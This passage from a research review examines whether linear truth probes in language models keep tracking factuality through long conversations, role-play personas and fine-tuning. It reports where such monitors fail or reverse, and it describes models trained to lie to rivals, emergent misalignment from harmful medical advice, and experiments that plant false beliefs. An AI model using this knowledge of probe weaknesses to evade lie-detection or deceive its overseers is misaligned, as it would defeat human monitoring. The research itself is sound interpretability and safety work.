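A probe for the model's own answer is useful only if it keeps tracking that answer throughout a conversation. A probe fitted on short factual questions might correctly mark "Canberra" as true, then give a different reading after a long and strange conversation, even though the network's parameters are the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), mainly using the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B. After some conversations, their probe rated false answers about the conversation's topic as more factual than true ones.

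### Fitting the direction and measuring the margin

Lampinen and colleagues used yes/no questions about basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and about the model itself ("Are you a large language model?"). A language model drafted the questions and then wrote a second version of each with the opposite answer, and the researchers filtered the results by hand. "Yes" and "No" are therefore correct equally often, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising the word "Yes".

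Each question appeared twice, once with "Yes" filled in as the model's reply and once with "No". The researchers recorded the residual stream at that answer token and trained a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to predict whether the answer was factual. Because they supplied the answers, they could also examine how the model represents replies it would not have given.

Let $\phi(q,a)$ be the probe's raw score for answer $a$ to question $q$, which is positive if the probe classes the answer as factual. With $a_i^+$ as the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ as the other one, the margin is

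$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i,a_i^+) - \phi(q_i,a_i^-)\right].$$

The researchers count "No" as the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences). To use invented figures, if the probe scores "No" at 2 and "Yes" at −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If "No" scores −2 and "Yes" scores 1 after a conversation, the question subtracts 3, because the probe now scores the non-factual answer higher.

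If both scores had fallen by 5 instead, the question would still add 3 to the margin. A shift that affects all answers equally doesn't change the margin, but it would affect a monitor that flags every answer below a fixed score. Lampinen and colleagues saw some of this kind of shift in a conversation about consciousness, where true and false answers both moved towards the non-factual side.

### Opposite day

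The first direction, fitted on questions with no conversation before them, reversed during a conversation in which the model was told to give false answers. The researchers opened the conversation by saying that it was opposite day and that the model should give the opposite of every real answer. The scripted reply played along by denying that it was opposite day, and two more exchanges gave examples, such as the claim that the Earth is larger than the Sun. After the first exchange, the direction separated true from false answers much less clearly, and after the examples it scored false answers above true ones. A direction fitted on ethics questions also reversed. Both reversals also appeared in Qwen3 14B, though with more noise.

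Gemma's own answers changed in the same way. It answered 99.0% of general questions correctly when they stood alone and 11.8% on opposite day. Like a probe fitted only on Alice's prompts in Mallen and colleagues' experiment, the direction may therefore track the answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this problem with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. When the model reports to a rival, the true value and the value it should report are always opposites, so a probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1.

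Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B to play the game until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally prompts had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value in rival prompts. A probe fitted on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000, so the network still had the true value despite the first probe's near-zero score. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may simply be reading a copy of the value, which the prompt states outright.

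Lampinen and colleagues used the same remedy. They added an opposite-day version of every training question but kept the labels factual, so "No" was still labeled correct for the question about sound in space. A weighted sum of "this is the expected answer" and "it is opposite day" can't fit these labels, for the same reason that the statement and whether Noor saw the swap weren't enough for a probe of her belief, so the probe has to use something closer to the truth of the answer.

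Even with the new training set, the direction could track what the current speaker accepts as true rather than what is true. The examples separate what is true from what the model should say, but they include no speaker who sincerely holds a false view. Someone playing opposite day, for instance, says that the Earth is larger than the Sun without believing it.

### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

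The researchers then replayed two scripted conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was part of a published conversation with another model about whether it was conscious. In the other, written by a language model, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some spiritual traditions) and eventually calls itself a god. They chose the second topic partly because its right answers are less open to dispute. After each exchange, they measured the margin on general questions and on questions about the topic.

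For general questions, the margin stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions about the topic, it became negative in both conversations. The accuracy of Gemma's answers followed a similar pattern:

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
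| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Since "Yes" and "No" are right equally often, a general tendency to agree would leave accuracy near 50%. To get every chakra question wrong, the model has to answer according to what each question claims. But the percentages would fit sets as small as 22 questions on consciousness and 18 on chakras, so a single answer may change accuracy by about five percentage points.

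The fall on identity questions after the chakra conversation shows that "general" questions are sometimes related to the topic, since an assistant that has called itself a god has some reason to deny being a language model. The margin on general facts stayed stable partly because the researchers chose a layer where the probe worked on general questions in these same conversations. The 95% accuracy of the answers does not depend on that choice, and it is evidence that the model retained general facts.

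Directions fitted without the opposite-day examples reversed in much the same way during both conversations. Whatever reverses when the model talks about chakras is therefore not just the tendency those examples were meant to remove.

The layer made little difference either. Lampinen and colleagues found no layer in Gemma where the probe worked well on general facts but did not reverse on the conversation's topic. Factuality became reliably readable at around layers 24 to 26, and the reversal was already present there and continued through the later layers. In the "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues, by contrast, probes on middle layers usually gave the right answer, and some on later layers followed the model's output.

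They also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's side as closely as its replies allowed, to check that the effect did not depend on a script from another model. The readings changed in a similar way. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the smaller 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of long contexts. They could not run this test on Qwen3 14B because it scored only 52.2% on the consciousness questions even without a conversation.

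Some sensitivity to context is necessary, because a network could not represent that Anna's cup is red without using the story. But *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that even context with no bearing on a sentence's truth noticeably moved the sentence's position along such directions. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, computed a truth vector for each statement, which is the difference in activations between a true and a false completion. They then measured the angle between the vectors computed with and without a passage of context. A reversal like Gemma's would tend to push this angle above 90 degrees. Passages that contradicted what the models had learned changed the angle more than passages that agreed with it. The angle was roughly 90 degrees in the early layers and narrowed in the middle ones, but when the passage contradicted learned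 knowledge, it widened again in the later layers of three of the four models.

### Taking sides, being corrected and telling stories

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin began to swing back and forth with the side Gemma was playing. The arguments on both sides stayed in the text, so the readings did not simply drift in one direction as the conversation got longer. However, the side being played and the most recent argument change together, so the margin would also swing if the direction tracked only the most recent argument. Asking the questions right after the opponent has spoken, but addressing them to the first side, could distinguish these explanations.

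The researchers also added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation, in which the user reveals that the model has been under evaluation and asks it to review its replies. The scripted assistant calls them misleading. The margin on chakra questions moved a long way back but stayed below zero. The margin on general facts unexpectedly shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

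Explicit fiction had much less effect. In these scripts, the user asks for a science-fiction story, the assistant writes one, and the user then asks related questions. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly changed the readings. A story about a language model with the same name as the tested model that becomes conscious changed them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did.

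In both formats, the unusual claims appear in the assistant's own messages, so their presence alone doesn't explain the reversal. The difference seems to be whether the assistant presents them as its own view. This fits Steele and colleagues' finding that when an object had one colour in a painting and another in reality, a question that mentioned neither context usually got the real colour. The model apparently treats a question that follows a story as being about the real world, but treats the same kind of question as addressed to a god if the assistant has been speaking as one.

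The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the conversations also have more exchanges than the stories. A better control would spread the same claims over the same number of exchanges and make clear in each one that the assistant was writing fiction.

### Role-play or changed knowledge?

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play rather than a deeper change in what the model knows or "believes". Their main evidence is how quickly the readings change during the argument and move back after the correction. They also point out that replayed conversations have similar effects to live ones, so the readings can change even when the model didn't write the words itself. This is weaker evidence, because a model that was treating false claims as information could also do so when they came from a script.

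A conversation doesn't change the network's parameters, so what it learned in training is still stored there. But while Gemma speaks as the chakra enthusiast, its activations may represent both the ordinary answer and the character's, or only the character's. A negative margin is consistent with both, because it shows only that one direction ranks the answers in reverse.

One way to distinguish them is to train a new probe on several role-play conversations, with factual labels, and test it on a conversation about another topic. If a single direction ranked both general and topic-related answers correctly there, the ordinary answer would still be present. Another way is to continue the chakra conversation and ask Gemma what a physiologist would say, or to ask for practical medical advice that depends on the facts, without mentioning chakras. Correct answers would show that the network can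 still use what it learned. But such questions might themselves draw the model out of the role, and Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that even their plain yes/no questions could do this.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, carried out something close to the probe test on the same model. They used a one-line instruction to make Gemma 3 27B play 15 characters with false views, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They then scored pairs of replies, one from the character and one from the ordinary assistant, both placed after the character's instruction. A probe that an earlier study had fitted on honest and untruthful instructions reached an AUROC of only 0.201, so it mostly preferred the character's false answers. A new probe, whose training included questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer, reached 0.900.

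Such training is similar to the opposite-day examples, but the direction mostly held here, whereas it reversed in the chakra conversation. The ordinary answer therefore seems to remain readable in at least some roles. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) likewise reports that truth readings change little when models play historical figures. However, von Klinski and colleagues tested single questions rather than long conversations, and they read the token that ends the reply rather than the answer word. Either difference could affect the readings. Their probe was also less reliable for fictional worlds, with an AUROC of 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

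### Monitoring and steering with a fixed direction

A monitor that interrupted a conversation whenever the probe read "non-factual" would tend to miss the chakra claims and might interrupt corrections. A much shorter exchange can also make a probe less reliable. Tran's probe, fitted on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers, ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.848. It fell to 0.649 after one message in which the user challenged the answer and suggested a wrong one.

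Fitting the direction without labels did not help. Lampinen and colleagues ran contrast-consistent search 100 times on Gemma's middle layer. This method looks for a direction that gives opposite answers complementary probabilities. They kept the 70 runs that correctly classified at least 90% of held-out general questions when no conversation came first. These directions usually did better than chance on the topic questions too, but after the conversations they usually scored at or below chance. Unlike the supervised probes, they also often fell below chance on the general questions after the conversations.

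The researchers took their main readings at a point where the answer was already in the text, so they needed a different direction for steering. They fitted this one at the token before the answer, to predict whether the right answer was "Yes". With no prior conversation, steering along it made Gemma say "Yes" more often, as expected. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made Gemma say "No" more often on chakra questions. On consciousness questions, it pushed Gemma towards "Yes" both before and after the conversation. Steering that works as expected in one long conversation may therefore not work the same way in another.

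These steering results don't show that the direction behind the margin influences what Gemma says. The activations read at the word "Yes" can't have caused that "Yes", although they might affect what the model writes next. Lampinen and colleagues have not established what mechanism changes the readings. Even a direction that gives very accurate readings may have little influence on the output. In the model trained to lie to rivals, the direction that Jayabahu fitted on both kinds of prompt separated the two secret values perfectly, but adding it to the activations produced at most two truthful answers in 1,000.

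## Historical figures: does playing a role change what the model represents as true?

Historical figures are easier to study than Gemma's chakra enthusiast, whose exact beliefs nobody can specify. Historians know roughly what Charles Darwin accepted in 1882, and a large language model can identify which of those ideas later turned out to be wrong. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play Darwin and 14 other personas, then checked whether a linear truth probe rated the personas' mistakes as more true.

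### Falsehoods Darwin believed and falsehoods he rejected

Each statement has one label for whether it is true today and another for whether the persona would have accepted it. Sturgeon and colleagues give these examples for Darwin:

| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | Era-believed: the luminiferous aether transmits light | Era-false: the Sun orbits the Earth |
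| True today | Era-true: species evolve by natural selection | Era-disbelieved: the continents drift |

(The aether was the substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled through.)

The main comparison is between falsehoods that were widely accepted in Darwin's time, such as the existence of the aether, and those that were already rejected, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth. A probe that responds only to present-day truth should treat both kinds alike, whether or not the model is playing Darwin. If the role changes what the model represents as true, the probe should score the aether claim closer to true when the model plays Darwin, but not the claim about the Sun.

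Ten of the personas are real people, including Herodotus, Thucydides, Marie Curie, Alan Turing and Richard Nixon. The other five are types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer, which reduce the influence of any one person's biography. For each persona, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements of each kind, half about the persona's own field and half about general knowledge of the period. The two sets of falsehoods match only loosely in content. The era-believed prompt specified superseded theories and common misconceptions, while the era-false prompt also allowed invented historical events.

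### Four ways to make a Darwin

The experiments mainly used Llama 3.3 70B, with repeats on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. The simplest way to produce a persona was to describe Darwin's identity, period, style and limits of knowledge in a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. Another way was to include up to 32 first-person questions and answers about his life in the context, without naming him.

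The other two methods changed the network's parameters. For persona fine-tuning, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a copy of the model on 300 in-character answers written by Claude Sonnet 4. Open Character Training starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer in-character answers to its own out-of-character ones, then trains it on self-descriptions written as the character.

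The system prompt and fine-tuning both reliably got the models to take on the roles. When asked about their name, birthplace and so on, the models answered as the persona every time with the system prompt and 98.4% of the time after fine-tuning. Biographical facts worked less reliably. With all 32 facts, the models answered as the persona about half the time, nearly always for some famous figures and never for some obscure ones.

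Fine-tuning may have taught the model Darwin's voice more than his mistaken beliefs. All 15 personas answered the same 300 questions. The paper's example questions are about who Darwin is, whether people can change, and what smell takes him back somewhere, so they give him little reason to mention the aether.

For comparison, the researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. They trained Llama on harmful medical advice, without telling it to play a character, and 6% of its answers to unrelated open-ended questions were then misaligned, compared with none before.

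### The scale from 0 to 1

The researchers fitted each probe on 800 true and 800 false statements from an existing collection, and read the residual stream at a statement's last token. A probe's raw score $s$ has no natural unit, so they rescaled it:

$$z = \frac{s-\mu_F}{\mu_T-\mu_F}$$

Here $\mu_F$ is the average score of ordinary false statements and $\mu_T$ is the average score of ordinary true ones, so $z$ is 0 for a typical false statement and 1 for a typical true one. The lift is the change in $z$ caused by training. The researchers fitted a new probe and scale for models with changed parameters, because training can alter the truth direction.

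These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Falsehoods tested | Change on the 0–1 scale | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | Era-believed | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | Era-believed | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Harmful medical advice | A separate set | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the probe's scores for the aether and similar claims averaged 0.43, compared with 0.86 for era-true statements. Fine-tuning raised the average for these old theories by only 0.05, from about 0.38, so the probe scored them higher than ordinary falsehoods even before the model played a role.

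The second and third rows are not directly comparable. The 0.124 for character training is the lift for era-believed falsehoods minus the lift for era-false ones, read at layer 30, rather than a plain lift. On the same measure at layer 56, character training scored 0.201 and persona fine-tuning scored −0.029. On Qwen, the two figures were 0.089 and 0.047. Character training therefore still scores higher when both are measured the same way, at least with these probes.

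The model trained on medical advice was also tested on falsehoods about 13 other subjects. Its 0.28 increase is the average for two of them, denial of historical atrocities (0.29) and praise for people who committed them (0.27). Neither is related to medicine, so the training affected much more than the topic it covered. The increase was 0.16 for conspiracy theories and only 0.01 for plain factual errors. Statements praising the perpetrators are partly moral judgements, such as that Stalin was a great leader, so it isn't obvious what a truth probe measures there. Holocaust denial is a clearer case because it is false.

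More training on harmful material generally produced a larger lift. It was 0.21 with 4,000 examples, 0.28 with 7,049, and 0.51 with three harmful datasets combined. After that combined training, 38% of answers were misaligned. But in the most heavily trained models, the readings for ordinary false statements also rose, so part of the increase was not specific to atrocities.

### Why a gap of 0.93 fits a lift of 0.05

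Sturgeon and colleagues also report a "protection gap" of 0.93 for persona fine-tuning at layer 56, which looks much larger than 0.05. It measures something else, in different units:

$$\text{gap} = \Delta s_{\text{era-believed}} - \Delta s_{\text{era-false}}$$

Each $\Delta s$ is a change in the probe's raw score, so the gap is in raw score units. The lift is a fraction of the distance between an average falsehood and an average truth. For character training, the paper reports a gap of 0.56 in raw units and about 0.04 on the 0–1 scale with the original probe. If both figures come from the same readings, the distance from false to true is around 14 raw units, and a raw gap of 0.93 is only about 0.07 on the 0–1 scale.

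The gap can also be large when the persona's beliefs have not become more true at all. The changes in raw score at layer 30 show how:

| Statements | System prompt | Persona fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Era-believed | −0.91 | −0.07 |
| Era-false | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| Era-true | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| Modern facts the persona could not know | −1.73 | −1.18 |

Every kind of statement scored lower when the model played a role, probably in part because the probe was trained on plain text but applied to a formatted conversation. After fine-tuning, scores for the aether and similar claims hardly changed, while scores for falsehoods Darwin would have rejected fell by 1.67. The resulting gap of 1.60 comes almost entirely from that drop.

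The raw gap was still positive for all 15 personas with either a system prompt or fine-tuning, so playing a role does affect the two kinds of falsehood differently. The era-believed statements also fell less than true ones, which narrowed the distance between them. "Protection" is a good name for this effect, since the persona's mistaken beliefs fell less but did not cross over to the true side.

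If Llama had fully adopted Darwin's worldview, it should also have begun to represent continental drift as false. But prompting and persona fine-tuning did not lower the scores of truths the personas would have rejected relative to truths they accepted. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that these two sets of truths are not closely matched by topic. Open Character Training did lower the scores of the rejected truths on Llama, and weakly on Qwen.

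### Standing by a claim

A model that merely recites a false claim might drop it when somebody objects. So in the challenge test, the researchers wrote the false claim into the model's own earlier reply and had the user answer, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another language model then judged whether the reply defended the claim. In the downstream-reasoning test, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. For a claim about the aether, the question might be whether light could cross a space with no medium in it.

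In one example, the fine-tuned Darwin asserts that the aether exists. When challenged, he stays in the role but withdraws the claim, replying that he is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. Darwin's prompt describes him as modest and ready to admit uncertainty, but modesty can't be the main reason he backs down, because the same fine-tuned models defended the personas' true beliefs 64.9% of the time and the false ones about 14%. Present-day knowledge in the network seems to influence which of Darwin's claims he gives up.

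Character training raised the defence rate to 62.3%, close to the rate for the model trained on harmful advice. This training rewards in-character answers over out-of-character ones, so the model may have learned to stay in its role more firmly when challenged. The higher defence rate is therefore weaker evidence that the model's beliefs changed than it looks.

The 56% figure for the model trained on medical advice has a similar problem. It covers all 13 subjects, including simple factual errors such as "Paris is the capital of Germany". The model defended false claims at high rates on every subject, even though the probe readings for simple factual errors had barely changed. It also defended false claims more often than true ones (55% against 35%), whereas the original model did the reverse. Training on wrong answers may have taught the model to keep giving them, which would produce this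 pattern whether or not it represented them as true.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* shows that a model told to pretend can pass tests of belief based on its answers. Llama 3.3 70B, told to pretend that honey spoils quickly, scored 100% on four such tests, higher than a copy trained on 10,000 documents that stated the falsehood. When the false fact was that bleach is a good sports drink and the user was about to drink some, the same instruction worked only about 20% of the time. So a model may drop a pretence because it conflicts with the model's other training, in which case the score depends on the stakes as well as on what the model knows.

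The probe and the challenge test agree weakly. Across 1,800 era-believed statements, those that scored as more true on the probe were also more likely to survive a challenge ($r = 0.21$). The defence rate rose from roughly 7% for statements one standard deviation below the average score to 27% for those one standard deviation above it. The correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation, so the probe is poor at predicting whether any single statement will survive.

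Some old theories are more plausible than others, which could raise both the probe score and the defence rate. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with the change in score after fine-tuning, and the correlation fell only to 0.15. However, both analyses used layer 30. Sturgeon and colleagues report elsewhere that a probe fitted on plain text still works on Llama's formatted conversations in deeper layers but falls to chance in shallow ones, which they give as their reason for choosing a deeper layer.

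### What else could move the probe

Sturgeon and colleagues accept that the probe may respond to how plausible or likely a statement is rather than to whether the network treats it as true. But they showed that it doesn't just detect what a persona would endorse. A separate probe distinguished era-believed from era-false statements with 95.2% accuracy, but its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. With no persona, the truth probe also rated the two kinds of falsehood about equally, which would be unlikely if it measured only how often people had once asserted them.

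Likelihood can change with the context, though. After a prompt about Victorian England, a sentence about the aether is a more natural thing to read, and a probe that tracked likelihood would show exactly this kind of protection. The control experiments make this a serious concern. These are the gaps at layer 30 of Llama when the context contained 32 questions and answers:

| Content of the questions and answers | Gap in raw units |
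|---|---|
| Facts about the persona's own life | 0.88 |
| Facts about the other personas' lives, mixed together | 0.67 |
| Neutral encyclopedia facts | 0.33–0.36 |

About three quarters of the effect therefore appeared with biographies of the wrong people. The effect also appeared for personas the model never identified from the facts, so much of it doesn't depend on a particular character. On Qwen, only the matching biographies produced a positive gap, but those results were much noisier.

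Another problem is that training can change the truth direction itself. Persona fine-tuning barely changed it, with a cosine of about 0.97 between the old and new directions. Training on medical advice lowered the cosine to 0.58 in Llama and 0.35 in Qwen 2.5 14B, so a new probe could have picked up something other than truth. The researchers checked this by reading the misaligned Llama with the original probe and scale. The lift for atrocity denial rose from 0.29 to 0.48, so the result doesn't depend on refitting the probe.

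Character training did not pass this check as cleanly. Its gap of 0.201 at layer 56 fell to 0.04 with the original probe and scale. When the researchers kept the original direction but recalculated where ordinary true and false statements fell along it, the gap became 0.39. They conclude that the original scale caused the drop and that the shift is real. However, moving the zero point can't change the difference between two scores, so the gap must have grown because the scale became much shorter, meaning that ordinary true and false statements had moved much closer together along the original direction. This makes it less clear that the direction still measures truth.

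Which method shows the larger gap depends on the probe. On Qwen, the original probe gives a gap of 0.089 for persona fine-tuning and 0.050 for character training, while refitted probes give 0.047 and 0.089. Removing the direction that separates era-believed from era-false statements left 61% of the character-training gap in Llama, so topic doesn't explain all of it. Still, the evidence for the middle row of the spectrum is less secure than the evidence for the last.

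The position of the statements also matters. Sturgeon and colleagues put each one in the user's turn, so the probe may have measured how the network rates a claim made to Darwin rather than one made by him. Lampinen and colleagues found their reversed readings at the assistant's answers, after much longer conversations. Sturgeon and colleagues report that placing statements in the assistant's turn doesn't significantly change their results, but the appendix they cite for this describes a different check.

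The amount of training also does not explain the difference between role-play and misalignment. When two Llama models were trained on equal numbers of examples with the same settings, the lift was 0.17 for the one trained to be Ada Lovelace and 0.44 for the one trained on medical advice, and they defended their false claims 3.3% and 45.8% of the time, respectively. On Qwen, with the smaller of the two amounts of training, both lifts were close to zero, but the defence rates still differed widely. These runs used only one persona.

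### A new character or new beliefs?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one way to interpret these results. Like Andreas, Marks and colleagues suggest that a language model learns to write as many different people. They add that later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant that users talk to. On this view, the network is something like an author, and the Assistant is a character with its own beliefs. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have written the mistake on purpose or may not know it is wrong.

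When the model plays Darwin, it seems to make the false claim about the aether deliberately, since the probe reading stays low and the character often gives the claim up. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment is different in kind, because role-play selects a character the model already has, while training on harmful advice partly changes how the model represents the world.

Marks and colleagues also explain emergent misalignment as a change of character. Giving bad medical advice is evidence that the Assistant is the sort of person who would do so, perhaps a malicious one who may also deny atrocities. They cite an experiment on GPT-4o in which a feature that controlled emergent misalignment was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. On this account, the lift of 0.28 could reflect the views of a nastier Assistant while the author's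 knowledge stays the same. One could test this by asking the misaligned model to answer as a careful historian and reading the probe again. If atrocity denial returned to its old score, the lift would come from the character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account explains.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests more directly whether a model will write a mistake because its character is supposed to make it. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 documents which said that Qwen3 believes some falsehood, for example about the chemistry of lipoic acid, and which made clear that the belief was false. The model then stated the falsehood more often when a system prompt told it that it was Qwen3 than when the prompt told it that it was Claude. An instruction to role-play Qwen3 had the largest effect.

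The model adopted the false belief only to a moderate degree, and much less when the mistake could hurt the user. When the documents were only in the prompt, the model could report that Qwen3 held the false belief but did not adopt it. The researchers count this as a largely negative result, because a model that simply predicted its character should have made the character's mistakes more often. They measured only answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network's representation of the facts changed when it did adopt the falsehood.

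### Dead presidents and lost dates

Role-play can make a model's answers less accurate even when nobody asks it to hold a false belief. *Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) had four models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked them who was US president in various years. Without a role, all four models answered every question correctly. In a role, accuracy on the questions they answered fell to about 92% in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1 nano, but hardly changed in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accuracy also fell when the models played living people, so the character's death can't be the whole cause.

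The models also rarely limited their answers to what their characters could have known. When asked about presidents from after the character's death, Llama declined to answer 18.7% of the time and often gave the name anyway. One model playing Marie Curie said it did not know who the 46th president was, then claimed to have asked her husband, who said it was Joe Biden.

Bai and colleagues then fitted a linear probe to Llama's activations to classify figures as dead or alive. Its accuracy was nearly 100% when the prompt asked about the person, but only about 85% when the prompt told the model to be that person. They also fitted probes to predict the year a question referred to. The typical error rose from 2.6 years without a role to 10.8 years with one, although the order of the dates stayed almost the same. They conclude that role-play shifts the model's internal timeline.

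Each probe was fitted and tested under the same conditions, so it could have corrected for a shift in the dates that was the same for every character. The larger error therefore suggests that the shift varies between characters, or that the role adds noise. A probe that took the character into account might still recover the correct date.

The largest fall in accuracy came on yes-or-no questions about when works of art were released. Llama's accuracy dropped from 85.0% to 38.6%, yet the error of the corresponding date probe rose only from 7.3 to 7.7 years. Such a small increase is unlikely to explain a fall of 46 points. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the model playing its role faithfully. A character who died in 1900 might well say no when asked whether a film came out in 1987, and the scoring would count that answer as an error rather than a refusal.

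When the researchers gave the models each character's year of death and told them to check it against the question, Llama correctly declined far more questions, but its accuracy on the ones it should have answered fell by a further 6.5 points. Those mistakes are harder to attribute to acting, because the researchers had told the model to answer correctly about anything that happened while the character was alive.

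## What the readings measure: the experiments compared

The probes in these experiments have similar names but measure different things. "Reality", "truth" or "factuality" may refer to what is true in a story, to what a network learned in training, or to the answer it is about to give. The table shows which quantities each main experiment changes. "No" means a quantity stays fixed or plays no part. The last column covers changes to activations but not to parameters.

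| Experiment | Character's belief | Story reality | Learned knowledge | Model's statement | Where it reads | Intervenes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, through the statement tested | No | No | Attention heads at the end of a statement | Yes |
| Bortoletto and colleagues | Yes | Yes, through the statement tested | No | No | Residual stream at the end of a statement | Yes, without using the probes |
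| Prakash and colleagues | Yes | Never conflicts with a belief in the main stories | No | Follows the belief | Story, question and final token | Yes |
| Steele and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Follows the question | Color word and end of the question | Yes |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Yes (Alice) | Yes (the review's sentiment) | No | Both answers supplied | End of the supplied answer | No |
| Mallen and colleagues | Yes (Bob) | No | Yes | Follows the named speaker | End of the question or supplied answer | No |
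| Wang and colleagues | Yes (the user) | No | Yes | Often follows the user | Answer position | Yes |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Yes (the model's role) | No | Yes | Both answers supplied | "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's turn | Yes, with a separate direction |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | Yes (the persona) | No | Yes | Tested separately | End of a statement in the user's turn | No |

No experiment in the table varies both what is true in the story and what the model learned in training. In the first five, the facts depend only on the text. In the last four, the right answers come from training, and no story overrides them.

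### What a story makes true

No network learned in training what is in Noor's pitcher, so a probe that correctly reads "almond milk" as real must be using information the network took from the story. Zhu and colleagues also treat this reading as the model's own belief, which assumes that the network represents what a story states in the same way as it represents the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital. The network might instead mark the almond milk as true in this text and have a separate mark for what is true in the world. The two marks would always match for Noor's milk, so her story can't show whether the network has one or both.

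In the example of Anna's cup, "In reality the cup is red" is also part of an invented text, so a router that selects "red" may only be selecting what the narrator presents as true.

Models need learned knowledge to understand such stories, for example to infer that a torn net is no longer in perfect condition. But they learned nothing in training about this particular net that could contradict the text.

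### Three capitals of France

A story about a well-known fact could separate the two. Suppose that in the story the capital of France has moved to Lyon. Camille, who has been at sea, has heard a false rumour that the new capital is Marseille. The model learned in training that the capital is Paris.

| Statement | True for Camille | True in the story | True according to training |
|---|---|---|---|
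| The capital is Marseille | Yes | No | No |
| The capital is Lyon | No | Yes | No |
| The capital is Paris | No | No | Yes |

A researcher could take a factuality probe trained on plain facts and apply it to these statements after the story. If the probe ranks Paris highest, it reflects the model's learned knowledge. If it ranks Lyon highest, it reflects the text, and if it ranks Marseille highest, it reflects Camille's belief. Accuracy against story reality would be a poor measure here, because a probe that calls all three statements false gets two right, while one that calls only the Paris statement true gets one right.

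The rumour is needed because a character who had missed the news would still believe the capital was Paris, which matches what the model learned in training. In standard false-belief stories, the character likewise keeps an outdated belief, so these stories would not work for facts the model has already learned.

A full test set would also need stories in which some of the views agree. A statement can be true or false according to Camille, the story and the training data, so the set should contain all eight combinations in equal numbers, just as Noor's story covers four. Negated statements such as "The capital is not Paris" would show whether a probe responds only to how often "France" and "Paris" occur together.

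The questions should also be unambiguous. "In fact the cup is" has one sensible answer, but "In fact the capital of France is" could refer to the story or the real world. It would be better to ask separately for the capital in the story, according to Camille, and in the real world. As with the user's belief about Australia, the probes should read the activations both before and after the question.

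An interchange intervention could then test whether the network uses the three answers separately. If another story makes Nice the capital, copying its story-reality subspace into this one should change the answer about the story to Nice and leave the other two as Marseille and Paris.

### When the text contradicts training

Published experiments cover parts of this design. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) gives the model a statement such as "Paris is the capital of Italy" and then has it complete "Paris is the capital of". It counts "Italy" as an answer from the context and "France" as one from training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) studies similar conflicts about world capitals and finds that their phrasing matters a lot. Both measure the model's output, and a model that answers "Italy" may only be copying the previous sentence.

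*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) trained a linear probe on the internal activations of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to distinguish medical treatments from non-medical terms, using each term on its own. When the model was then given false medical evidence in which a toaster was the treatment, the probe consistently classed "toaster" as a treatment after about six mentions. Random sentences from medical trials did not have this effect, so a medical setting alone doesn't explain it.

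The paper interprets this as a rapid loss of what the model had learned about toasters. But in that text a toaster is a treatment, so a model that followed the text correctly could produce the same reading. As with the physician's endorsements, a new probe fitted to such texts would have to fail to show that the model had lost the ordinary meaning.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured the conflict more directly. They put a false claim in a field of the prompt reserved for facts and decoded the middle layers of Qwen3-8B with a Jacobian lens. This is a version of the logit lens that first translates a layer's activations into the form used by the last layer:

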